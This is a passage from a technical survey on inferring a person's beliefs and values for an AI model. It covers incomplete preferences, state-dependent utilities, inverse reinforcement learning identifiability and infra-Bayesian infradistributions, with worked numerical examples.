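- W's advantage over the even chance is enough to make up for getting c in state 1 in place of a 90% chance of the best consequence.
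- W's advantage is also enough to make up for getting a 10% chance of the best consequence in state 2 in place of c.

Write d for the expected utility of W minus 0.5, and u₁(c) and u₂(c) for the utility of c in states 1 and 2. The last two judgements then become

d ≥ p(1) · (0.9 − u₁(c)) and d ≥ p(2) · (u₂(c) − 0.1).

If c has the same utility in both states, at least one of the right-hand sides is positive, because no number is both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1. So d must be positive. Nau calculates that the lowest value of W across all agreeing pairs is 0.564314, reached with probabilities of 0.41, 0.1 and 0.49 for the three states and a utility of about 0.743 for c.

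If the utility of c can vary between states, d can be zero. With the same three probabilities, and with c worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, both right-hand sides are zero and W is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.5. A6 doesn't exclude a taste that changes this much between states, because the last two judgements compare lotteries in a single state only in combination with W, which isn't constant. Nau checks that no useful conditional comparison of constant lotteries follows from the four judgements. The lower bound for W stays at 0.5, although no agreeing pair gives W a value close to that.

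### A stronger axiom and an argument about missing preferences

Nau's remedy, A6*, extends the axiom to comparisons that come mixed with something else. Let C again be the cone of favourable differences. Let b be the difference between two constant lotteries, and write E·b for that difference received only if E occurs. Let p be the lower probability of E, which must be positive, and q the upper probability of F. A6* requires that

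if d and d + E·b are in C, then d + (p/q) F·b is in C,

where d now stands for any difference between two acts. In words, if an advantage d is large enough to absorb the possible loss b in event E, it is also large enough to absorb a suitably scaled-down version of b in event F.

Every probability/utility pair satisfies this. If b is a gain, d has no loss to offset. If b is a loss, d must be worth at least p times the loss, since E has a probability of at least p. F has a probability of at most q, so the expected loss from the scaled loss in F is at most p/q times q times the original loss, which is also p times the loss. In the example, applying A6* once raises the lower bound for W from 0.5 to 0.54, and repeated applications bring it towards 0.564314.

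Nau proves that A1 to A5 and A6* hold if and only if the representing set is the convex hull of a set of probability-utility pairs, meaning the pairs together with all their averages. He also shows how to construct this set from a finite list of judgements by finding every v that satisfies them, keeping only those that split into a probability and a utility function, and then adding back their averages. If no pair remains after the second step, the judgements contradict each other. The second step is the hardest to compute because the pairs lie on a curved surface.

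With finitely many prizes, an easier-to-read condition can replace A6*. Take four acts f, g, h and j, and a fixed mixing weight. For each state s, let h(s) and j(s) be the constant acts that always yield the lotteries h and j yield in s. Suppose that, for every s, mixing f with h(s) is at least as good as mixing g with j(s). Then mixing f with h must be at least as good as mixing g with j. Monotonicity is the special case in which f and g are the same act. It is enough when preferences are complete, but the general condition is needed when they are incomplete.

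Teddy Seidenfeld proposed a different remedy, which Nau discusses. Under the original axioms, the person in the example can't consistently rank a 54% chance of the best consequence at least as high as W. Seidenfeld's principle of *indirect reasoning* says that she must then prefer W. This gives the same bound of 0.564314 without A6*. The argument for the principle is that she might have to choose between W and the 54% chance, and it seems odd to let her choose something she could never consistently prefer. Nau replies that the point of giving up completeness was to let people choose between options they can't rank, so choosing the 54% chance doesn't commit her to preferring it.

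Which side of the dispute an assistant should take depends on what it knows about the person's tastes. If it has good reason to think that c is worth the same to her in every state, it should assume that this also holds for the preferences she hasn't expressed, and take W over the 54% chance. If it has only noticed that her stated preferences don't violate A6, it would be overconfident to make that assumption.

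### Strict preference and almost state-independent utilities

Nau takes weak preference ("at least as good as") as the basic relation, while Seidenfeld and colleagues, in their earlier 1995 paper, start from strict preference. They allow countably many prizes and divide the possible states into finitely many groups. The set of probability-utility pairs can consist of isolated points, so they can't use the standard geometric proof and instead extend the incomplete ranking one step at a time. Each step assigns an act an exact utility from the interval that the ranking so far leaves open, until the ranking is complete on all lotteries with finitely many prizes. Different choices at these steps produce different utilities, which together form a convex set that represents the original ranking on those lotteries.

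To derive probabilities and tastes from this set, they add two axioms about state-independence. The resulting utilities are only "almost" state-independent, meaning that, with high probability, the value of a lottery varies between states by no more than some small amount ε. One of their examples, which also works with Ben and Cara's numbers, shows why they can't guarantee more. A new ranking keeps the couple's shared strict preferences and adds two more: c is preferred to a 30% chance of the best consequence, and a 70% chance of the best consequence is preferred to c. Cara is indifferent about the first comparison and Ben about the second, so neither of their pairs agrees with the new ranking. Only the averages of the two pairs agree with it, and none of these averages is itself a pair, although some come arbitrarily close to Ben's or Cara's.

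Nau's framework can't express this ranking, because a weak preference has to come with a definite margin. Suppose we add to the couple's ranking that c is at least as good as a 31% chance. This removes Cara and the averages closest to her. Under every remaining average, c is worth at least 0.32 in state 2. A6 then requires the same minimum in state 1, which removes further averages and raises the minimum in state 2 to 0.40, then to 0.56, and so on until only Ben is left. So a small statement about taste has fixed the couple's probability at 0.3. If we also add that a 69% chance is at least as good as c, no pair is left and the judgements are inconsistent.

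Galaabaatar and Karni also start from strict preference, and their main results are two sets of axioms for the general model with several probabilities and several utilities. If an agent strictly prefers neither of two acts to the other, she could be indifferent between them or have no ranking of them. As Karni and Vierø explain, Galaabaatar and Karni define f to be at least as good as g if every act strictly preferred to f is also strictly preferred to g. Ann strictly prefers a 55% chance to the even chance but not to X, so the even chance isn't at least as good as X. She also strictly prefers a lottery with a 90% chance of c and a 10% chance of the best consequence to X, but not to the even chance, so X isn't at least as good as the even chance. The two are therefore unranked.

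Most of these results need a finite set of prizes, and McCarthy and colleagues show that representation can fail without one. Whenever the space of options has uncountably many dimensions, as with lotteries over all sums of money, some ranking satisfies independence and a standard continuity axiom, but no set of expected-utility functions represents it. Nau conjectures that his results would extend to continuous quantities under suitable smoothness conditions, but he doesn't prove it.

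### Measuring the two kinds of incompleteness

Karni and Vierø propose three measures of incompleteness in a person's preferences, each a range of options she can't rank against a given one. For beliefs, the measure is the range of lotteries with the same two payoffs as a bet on an event that she can't rank against that bet. For tastes, it is the range of sure sums she can't rank against a lottery. For overall incompleteness, it is the range of sure sums she can't rank against the bet. They also design payment schemes that give her a reason to report these ranges truthfully.

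If her preferences fit the free-pairing model, the belief measure equals the width of her probability range for the event, whatever the payoffs and her utilities. The overall measure is not the sum of the belief and taste measures. Suppose a bet pays $100 or nothing, her probability of winning ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and her utility for money has the form −e^(−ax), where her risk aversion, a, ranges from 0.001 to 0.004. The bet is worth between $8.38 and $48.75 to her, a range of about $40.40. Her belief range of 0.4, multiplied by the $100 stake, is $40. Her taste range is about $1.20 for a lottery with a 10% chance of winning and $3.70 for one with a 50% chance, and adding either to the $40 gives more than the overall range. If she settled on a = 0.004, the overall range would shrink to about $36.70, although her beliefs would be as imprecise as before.

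Karni and Vierø prove that the overall range divided by the stakes approaches the belief range as the stakes shrink, because attitudes to risk hardly matter for small bets. This suggests using small bets to isolate beliefs. Hill's point about stakes is a reason for caution, since a person may be more decisive about small bets than about large ones.

Their portfolio example shows another way to isolate beliefs. One security pays a dollar in state 1, and another pays a dollar in state 2. A person holds equal amounts of both, and she trades only if every pair in her set favours the trade. If her probability for state 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, she keeps her holdings as long as the price of the first security, in units of the second, is between 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Her utilities don't affect this range because she is equally rich in both states. With unequal holdings, the range would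 depend on her utilities too.

These measures don't detect links. Ann and the couple have the same range for p and the same range for u(c), but the value of Z is exact for the couple and ranges from 0.09 to 0.49 for Ann. To determine how much imprecision matters for a particular decision, a learner has to use the joint set.

### When tastes depend on the state

State-independence assumes that learning the state would change what a person expects to get, but not how good she thinks it is. Health is a common exception. Suppose that in state 1 Ann is well, and in state 2 she is ill and needs a treatment that costs $5,000. When she is well, she prefers $2,000 for certain to an even chance of $5,000. When she is ill, she prefers the even chance, because $2,000 won't pay for the treatment. This violates A6, and a learner can discover the violation by asking her about each state separately.

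If illness doubled the value of every sum of money, she would choose between lotteries the same way in both states and A6 would hold, but her bets would make illness look more probable than she thinks it is. Nau calls the assumption of state-independent utilities untestable for this reason, and the difficulty remains even when preferences are complete. Seidenfeld and colleagues also object to favouring state-independent utilities by convention, because they think people's values sometimes depend on the state.

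A mistake does more harm when an assistant relies on A6*. If c really were worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2 to the person in Nau's example, W could be worth only 0.5 to her. The assistant would value W at 0.564 or more and turn down a 54% chance that was better for her.

An assistant that doubts state-independence can assume only A1 to A5 and keep the convex set of functions v without splitting each one into a probability and a utility. The unsplit functions are enough to apply the unanimity rule. They are also enough if the assistant learns that state 2 is the true state, since it can then compare options by v(2, c) alone, and the unknown scale of that state's utilities doesn't affect the order. But if the assistant only has better evidence about how probable the states are, it needs to replace Ann's probabilities with its own and keep her utilities, which it can't do without separating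 the two.

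## What can be inferred about a person's beliefs and values from behaviour

Theorems that separate Ann's probabilities from her utilities assume that the utilities don't vary with the state. Her choices can't confirm this assumption, even if she ranks every pair of acts.

### Rescaling the states

Suppose for now that Ann's preferences are complete. She gives each of the two states a probability of 0.5, and the worst and best consequences have utilities of 0 and 1 in both states. If we double all her utilities in state 2 and halve that state's probability, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing them by their sum gives 2/3 and 1/3.

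| | Original description | Rescaled description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of state 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Utility of the best consequence in state 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of the best consequence in state 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of a bet on state 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of a bet on state 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The expected utility of every act is now 4/3 of what it was, so Ann makes the same choices under both descriptions. More generally, Tsakas (2023) explains in *Belief identification by proxy* that an analyst can replace a distribution p with any distribution q that gives every state nonzero probability, and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Choices stay the same because they depend only on the products of probability and utility, which don't change.

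Tsakas gives the example of a paralysed man who may recover. His wife is indifferent between having no insurance and buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must give him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she gives him a 50% chance.

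Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists didn't think it was a problem, since either description predicts the same choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. For example, an investor might ask a property expert about future house prices to guide her own decision.

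An assistant that acts for the wife has such a reason. Suppose it learns from a specialist that the chance of recovery is 50%, and the insurer now charges $30,000. The wife's past choices fit two readings equally well. If money is worth the same to her in both states, the policy is worth $50,000 and the assistant should buy it. If money is worth nine times as much to her after a recovery, the policy is worth only $10,000 and the assistant should decline.

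Rescaling is also why Nau calls state-independent utilities untestable. He cites, among other work on this, a 1983 paper by Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, which adds hypothetical preferences. The person compares acts supposing that the states have given probabilities. If the wife would pay $50,000 for the policy supposing a 50% chance of recovery, money is worth the same to her in both states. If she would pay only $10,000, money is worth nine times as much to her after a recovery. Her actual choices then reveal her own probabilities. However, the learner has to trust what she says she would do in a situation she isn't in.

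Tsakas's own solution uses actual bets on a second uncertain fact, called a *proxy*. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. The wife bets on whether he got the placebo, first on condition that he recovers and then on condition that he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she presumably doesn't care which pill he took, so these bets reveal her conditional probabilities. If they are 0.25 and 0.75, her overall probability of recovery must be 0.5 to match the known 50% chance of a placebo. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.25, which is also what she would believe if there were no trial. The method still assumes that she doesn't care which pill he took, which would be false if the drug had lasting side effects, for example. But this is easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care whether he recovers.

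### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Many value learners observe how people act over time instead of how they bet. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers from such behaviour a reward function r(s, a), the immediate payoff of taking action a in situation s. The field calls s a "state", meaning the person's current situation rather than a way the unknown facts might turn out. The method assumes that the person maximises the total of present and future rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor β. Economists call the same problem dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations.

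In the standard model, a person chooses better actions more often but not always. If Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of what follows, and π(a|s) is the probability that she takes it, then

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

with the amount of noise set to 1. Behaviour thus reveals how much better one action is than another in the same situation, but not how good the situation is. With three situations and two actions in each, for example, perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour provides three numbers, while there are six rewards to find. Her beliefs about where each action leads add another twelve unknowns, and her discount factor adds one more.

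The rewards that fit are easy to describe if the learner knows β and the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of moving from one situation to the next. Choose any number h(s) for each situation, and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s).

The reward r_h adds h to r when the person arrives somewhere and subtracts h when she leaves. These terms cancel along any path, except for the subtraction at the start, which she can't avoid, so she behaves the same under r_h as under r. Suppose Ann can take a bus to a park, and h is 5 for the park and 0 everywhere else. The learner could conclude that she enjoys taking the bus and dislikes whatever she does in the park. If the bus is then rerouted to a museum, r_h still includes the bonus for taking the bus, but the subtraction in the park no longer offsets it. A learner that relied on r_h would put her on the bus too often.

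*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that, for given p and β, expert behaviour identifies rewards only up to this kind of change, however much data there is. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the matching result that, for every way of assigning long-run values to the situations, exactly one reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal. It then selects among these functions for simple structure.

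A common alternative is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every situation. For example, in a study of serialised-fiction readers described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero. The anchor has much the same role as state-independent utility in the theory of bets, since both fix, for every state, a number that behaviour does not determine. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions when the environment changes.

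Observing the same person in different environments helps more. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the rewards up to a constant. They also describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A method that learned a reward tied to the original body failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl with a method designed to separate the reward from the body's dynamics. However, the guarantee for the second method requires deterministic dynamics and rewards that don't depend on the action. Ambiguous rewards do less harm when the environment stays the same. For example, a system trained on 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

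All these results treat the transition probabilities as known, usually by assuming that the person's beliefs about them are correct, which economists call *rational expectations*. If the rewards are known instead, the learner can infer the person's beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win their service games, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) could use the players' choices of serve to estimate how the players think each serve affects their chances of winning.

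Recent work studies what can still be inferred from behaviour when less is known. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying how a person discounts the future requires further data or assumptions. Once the discounting is identified, the utilities are uniquely determined within the paper's model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines which actions the agent might take in a new setting, given what its past behaviour leaves undetermined.

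*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) gives the most encouraging result for separating beliefs from values. It studies people who decide how much costly information to gather before they choose. In its benchmark case, separate observable variables shift two parts of the person's utility and a parameter for the cost of information. Without knowing the person's beliefs, which may be wrong, an analyst can identify the cost parameter and one part of the utility, but only certain features of the other part. If the analyst knows all of the utility, they can also recover the beliefs.

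### When the person may not choose well

The rescaling argument assumes that Ann maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all the person's biases, limits and false beliefs. A learner that knows the person's policy perfectly still has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it.

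Any reward function is consistent with a person's observed behaviour, because some planner turns that reward function into the observed policy. Suppose Ann buys a lottery ticket every week. She may care about nothing and have a planner that outputs "buy a ticket" whatever the reward. She may be rewarded only for doing exactly what she does, and maximise that reward. Or she may be penalised for doing exactly what she does, and have a planner that always picks the worst action.

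A preference for simplicity, the usual way to rule out explanations that seem contrived, does not rule out these three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying a planner to a reward takes little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each of the three can be built from the policy with a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of Ann's biases and tastes has to contain more information. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account also adds very little code, so a preference for simplicity can't rule out that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

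A mistake could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. Seeing Ann in more environments helps with ordinary reward ambiguity, but it doesn't help here because the reversed pair would predict the same behaviour in those environments too.

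The argument about simplicity isn't fully rigorous, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In some contrived languages, the realistic account would be the shortest. The results hold for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. They show that the learner needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that Ann usually tries to get what she wants, but they don't show that learning values is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions.

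### Liking the route or being misinformed

A person who takes a poor route may like it, or she may not know of a better one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for both explanations. It assigns probabilities to combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and a tendency to give in to temptation, and updates them as someone walks through a small grid of restaurants.

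In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open, but not if she knew it was closed. So even if her beliefs and tastes are exact, the learner's uncertainty about her beliefs is linked to its uncertainty about her tastes.

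Evans and colleagues compared the learner's explanations with people's. They told 120 participants that the walker had accurate knowledge and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. These participants rated explanations based on temptation highest. Another 71 participants, who had neither kind of information, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. People's assumptions about what someone knows therefore seem to affect the values they infer, although the earlier trips may explain part of the difference.

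In a third test, the walker chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, because temptation could explain her visits to the doughnut shop. Of 50 participants, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so they were nearly evenly split. Agreement with participants doesn't prove the inference accurate, since the walker had no real preferences to check against. The learner separated her preferences from other influences on her choices by using a specific model of how people plan and equal prior probabilities for all values within fixed ranges.

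In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) separate beliefs from rewards by learning the beliefs first. The learner infers how a person thinks her actions affect the world from her behaviour in tasks with known goals, then uses these beliefs to infer her goals in new tasks. One known task isn't enough, because the learner could explain anything she did by supposing that she thought every action led straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule out this explanation, provided that her beliefs are the same in all of them.

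Reddy and colleagues tested the first step with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and the learner found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then replaced each command with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but Reddy and colleagues inferred values only for simulated users in a grid world. There, a method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than their own method. They also report that learning the beliefs is usually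 too difficult when the rewards are unknown.

Later work on how observers interpret behaviour also tends to hold either beliefs or goals fixed. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) starts with a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, but assumes the person knows the environment perfectly, which excludes false beliefs. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people searching for objects, asks about a belief given a goal or about a goal given a belief. For instance, someone who walks past a container without looking inside and doesn't go back to it probably doesn't think the thing she wants is there.

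### A learner's ignorance and a person's indecision

So far the person has had exact beliefs and values that the learner didn't know. But a range of 0.3 to 0.7 in an assistant's records could also mean that the person's own belief or value is imprecise. Suppose the assistant has asked three people only a few questions so far. Dev gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 and c a utility of 0.6. Ella also gives state 1 a probability of 0.4, but her utility for c ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Finn gives c a utility of 0.6, but his probability for state 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

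| Question | Dev | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against lotteries with known odds | switches at 0.6 | no ranking between 0.3 and 0.7 | switches at 0.6 |
| Probability of state 1, if reported honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| X, the even chance or a postponement | X | may postpone | X |
| Y, the even chance or a postponement | the even chance | the even chance | may postpone |

Choices under known odds distinguish Ella from the other two. If the assistant always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, five answers from Dev narrow his range for u(c) from a width of 0.4 to about 0.01. Ella's range stays 0.4 wide however many questions the assistant asks. The assistant could then have nothing left to learn about her tastes, because "0.3 to 0.7" describes them correctly.

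Forced choices can hide imprecision in a person's beliefs or utilities, because the learner may mistake her inconsistent choices for noise. An option to postpone gives her another way to respond, but people also postpone because they expect to learn something, dislike deciding or are nearly indifferent. If she still postpones after one option is slightly improved, that can rule out near-indifference, but not the other two reasons.

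Finn's beliefs and values are harder to identify because rescaling also works on sets of probabilities and utilities. He would make the same bets if he were sure that each state had a probability of 0.5 but undecided about how much the best consequence was worth to him in state 1 relative to state 2, with the ratio ranging from 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 to 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. So we can't tell from his postponements whether he is unsure about the probabilities of the states or about how much winning is worth to him in each.

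A belief report can help, because Finn can say that he doesn't know the probability of state 1. But paying him for accuracy can bring the problem back, since a payment that depends on the state is itself a bet. Tsakas notes that nearly all methods for eliciting beliefs recover the probabilities that go with state-independent utilities, even if the person's actual beliefs differ. Bets on a proxy avoid this for someone with exact beliefs, but Tsakas's theorem assumes a single probability distribution, which Finn doesn't have.

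## How an infradistribution is built and where utility enters it

Finn can't give an exact probability because his beliefs are imprecise. The designers of an infra-Bayesian agent give it imprecise beliefs because they expect every exact hypothesis it can work with to be false.

### Why exact hypotheses fail

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of exact hypotheses, each a complete probability distribution over what it might observe. The usual guarantees for such learners assume *realizability*, meaning that the true distribution is on the list. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this assumption fails for an agent in the real world. The agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, so no hypothesis on the list can describe the whole world.

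Other agents cause the same difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. In that case, at least one player faces an opponent whose strategy is outside the class they assumed. Kosoy and Pathak are thinking of AI systems and their users, who have only partial information about each other's behaviour and goals.

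The usual alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best strategy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak note that such guarantees are hard to get when a learner has to act instead of just predicting labels. Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that a true hypothesis is on the list, but lets each hypothesis describe only part of the environment, like the one about the even-numbered bits. If the description is true, an agent that maximises its lowest expected utility over the matching credal set is guaranteed at least that expected utility. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked why the agent should consider the worst case rather than, say, the best. Kosoy answered that best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee.

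### From credal sets to a-measures

Let f be a function that gives the utility of each outcome. A credal set P values f at its *lower expectation*,

h(f) = min E_p[f], over all p in P.

For Ann's bet Y, with p between 0.3 and 0.7, this is 0.3.

The difficulties start when the agent makes an observation. Suppose one distribution in the set gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. If the agent conditions each distribution by Bayes' rule and keeps using maximin, it ignores that the observation was fifty times as probable under the first as under the second. Kosoy and Appel therefore keep a scale factor λ with each probability distribution μ and work with λμ, which doesn't have to add up to 1.

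Using the scale factor alone makes matters worse. As Shah points out, a distribution scaled down to a hundredth of its size gives every option a very low value, so it has more influence on the maximin choice even though the observation is evidence against it. Its values are low only because most of its expected utility came from branches that did not occur. The agent needs to record that utility too.

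Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In world 1, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In world 2, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two worlds.

| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | Lowest value |
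|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Maximin recommends always saying "tails". If the coin lands heads, saying "heads" earns 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, while saying "tails" earns 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. Both minimums are 0, so maximin no longer favors following the plan. To keep favoring it, the agent must remember what the tails branch contributed to the plan, which was 0.5 in world 1 and 0.25 in world 2. The agent multiplies the payoffs after heads by 0.5, the probability of heads, and adds these contributions. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in world 1 and 0.25 in world 2, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the higher minimum.

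The record is a number b ≥ 0. Kosoy and Appel call the pair (λμ, b) an *a-measure*, short for "affine measure", because it values f at

λE_μ[f] + b,

which is a linear function of f plus a constant. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who programmed a small agent of this kind, describe b as value that the observation has already settled.

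An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures that values f at the lowest value any member gives it. The set has to be closed and convex. If it contains a pair, it also contains every pair with the same λμ and a larger b, which makes no difference to h(f) because the larger b never gives the minimum. (Infinite sets of outcomes require a further compactness condition.) Finally, the set has to be normalised:

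h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1,

where 0 and 1 stand for the functions that give every outcome a utility of 0 or 1. In terms of pairs, at least one has b = 0, none has λ + b below 1, and at least one has λ + b equal to 1. If a set meets the other conditions but not this one, the agent can subtract h(0) from every b and then divide every λ and b by h(1) − h(0). This fails only if h(0) = h(1), in which case nothing the agent does affects its guaranteed value.

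### The same object as a function

We can also describe an infradistribution without mentioning pairs, by giving the value h(f) for every f. The function h is monotone, so raising the utility of an outcome never lowers h. It is also concave, so a mixture of two functions is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. For example, Ann's bets Y and Y′ are worth 0.3 each, but an equal mixture of them is worth 0.5. A single probability distribution would make h linear, so the mixture would be worth exactly the average.

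Kosoy and Appel prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. Every infradistribution gives a monotone, concave, normalised function h, and every such function that satisfies a continuity condition (and a compactness condition, if there are infinitely many outcomes) comes from exactly one infradistribution. This is because a concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it, and an a-measure corresponds to a straight line. To recover the set from h, we take every a-measure whose value λE_μ[f] + b is at least h(f) for every f.

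An infradistribution is *crisp* if it amounts to an ordinary credal set, with λ = 1 and b = 0 for every pair that matters to the minimum. This is the case exactly when

h(c + af) = c + a·h(f)

for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. If we multiply all utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them, a crisp infradistribution still ranks the options in the same way. A non-crisp one may not.

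Suppose an agent has 0.5 units of utility and can stake any part t of it, at even odds, on state 1. Under a credal set, the lowest expected utility is linear in t, so the agent should stake either everything or nothing. Now suppose the agent uses an infradistribution that combines two a-measures. The first is an ordinary distribution that gives state 1 probability 0.7. The second has λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, with all of its probability on state 2. The value of staking t is 0.5 + 0.4t under the first and 0.75 − 0.5t under the second. The lower of the two is highest at t ≈ 0.28, so the agent stakes a little over half of its utility. If we halve all the utilities, the values become 0.25 + 0.2t and 0.625 − 0.25t. The first is now lower for every possible stake, so the agent stakes everything.

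An economist who saw someone stake half of their money would probably attribute this to risk aversion, which is a matter of taste. Here the utility is linear and the caution comes from the infradistribution. Appel accepts this reading and says the duality lets us interpret all risk aversion as radical uncertainty about some part of the environment, combined with an expectation of the worst. Shah objected that something in reality should determine the set of a-measures, whereas this looks like finding a set that rationalises the agent's behaviour. Kosoy replied that a crisp infradistribution represents the claim that the true distribution is in the set, while a non-crisp one gives a guarantee whose strength varies with the true distribution. This explains what a non-crisp set means, but it doesn't help an observer tell caution from ignorance.

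### Mixtures and unions

Several infradistributions can be combined into one in two ways. A *mixture* gives each a weight, as Bayesian learning does with hypotheses, and the value of f is the weighted average w₁h₁(f) + w₂h₂(f). A *union* has no weights, and the value of f is the lower of h₁(f) and h₂(f). Aryal and colleagues call the first a classical mixture and the second a Knightian mixture, after the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty without probabilities. They note that the two can be nested in any order.

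Suppose the probability of state 1 is exactly 0.3 under one hypothesis and exactly 0.7 under another. An equal mixture of the two makes Ann's bet Y worth 0.5, just as if the probability were exactly 0.5, whereas their union makes it worth 0.3.

The difference between a mixture and a union matters for the objection that a maximin agent would only guard against disasters. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to an ordinary hypothesis h₁ and 0.05 to a hypothesis on which anything may happen, including a disaster that makes every option worth 0. The mixture values f at 0.95·h₁(f), so the agent ranks its options as it would under h₁. In a union of the two hypotheses, every option would be worth 0 and the agent would have no basis for choosing. Kosoy thinks an infra-Bayesian agent, which weights many hypotheses, assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

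### Utility as an input

Before an agent has updated, its infradistribution has no utility function built into it, because the function h takes f as an input and f can be anything. If the assistant changes its estimate of u(c) from 0.3 to 0.7, the value of Ann's act X also rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but the credal set for the two states stays the same. An assistant that worked for both Ann and Ben could use one credal set and supply a different f for each.

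A non-crisp starting point doesn't contain anyone's utility function, but unlike a crisp one, it has constants b, which are amounts of utility and so only make sense on a fixed scale. This is why halving the utilities changed the size of the stake.

A particular utility function enters when the agent updates. Let Z be the set of outcomes that are still possible after an observation, and let 1_Z be the function that is 1 on Z and 0 elsewhere. The updated infradistribution has to value functions that are defined only on Z, whereas h needs a utility for every outcome. Kosoy and Appel fill the gap with a function g, the *off-branch value*, which specifies how well things go where the observation did not occur. The updated value of f is

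(h|g)(f) = [h(1_Z f + (1−1_Z)g) − h((1−1_Z)g)] / [h(1_Z + (1−1_Z)g) − h((1−1_Z)g)].

The first term is the value of a complete plan that yields f on Z and g elsewhere. Subtracting h((1−1_Z)g) makes the updated value of the constant function 0 equal to 0, and the division makes the updated value of the constant function 1 equal to 1.

In terms of pairs, the agent first restricts each μ to Z, without scaling it back up, and adds

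λE_μ[(1−1_Z)g]

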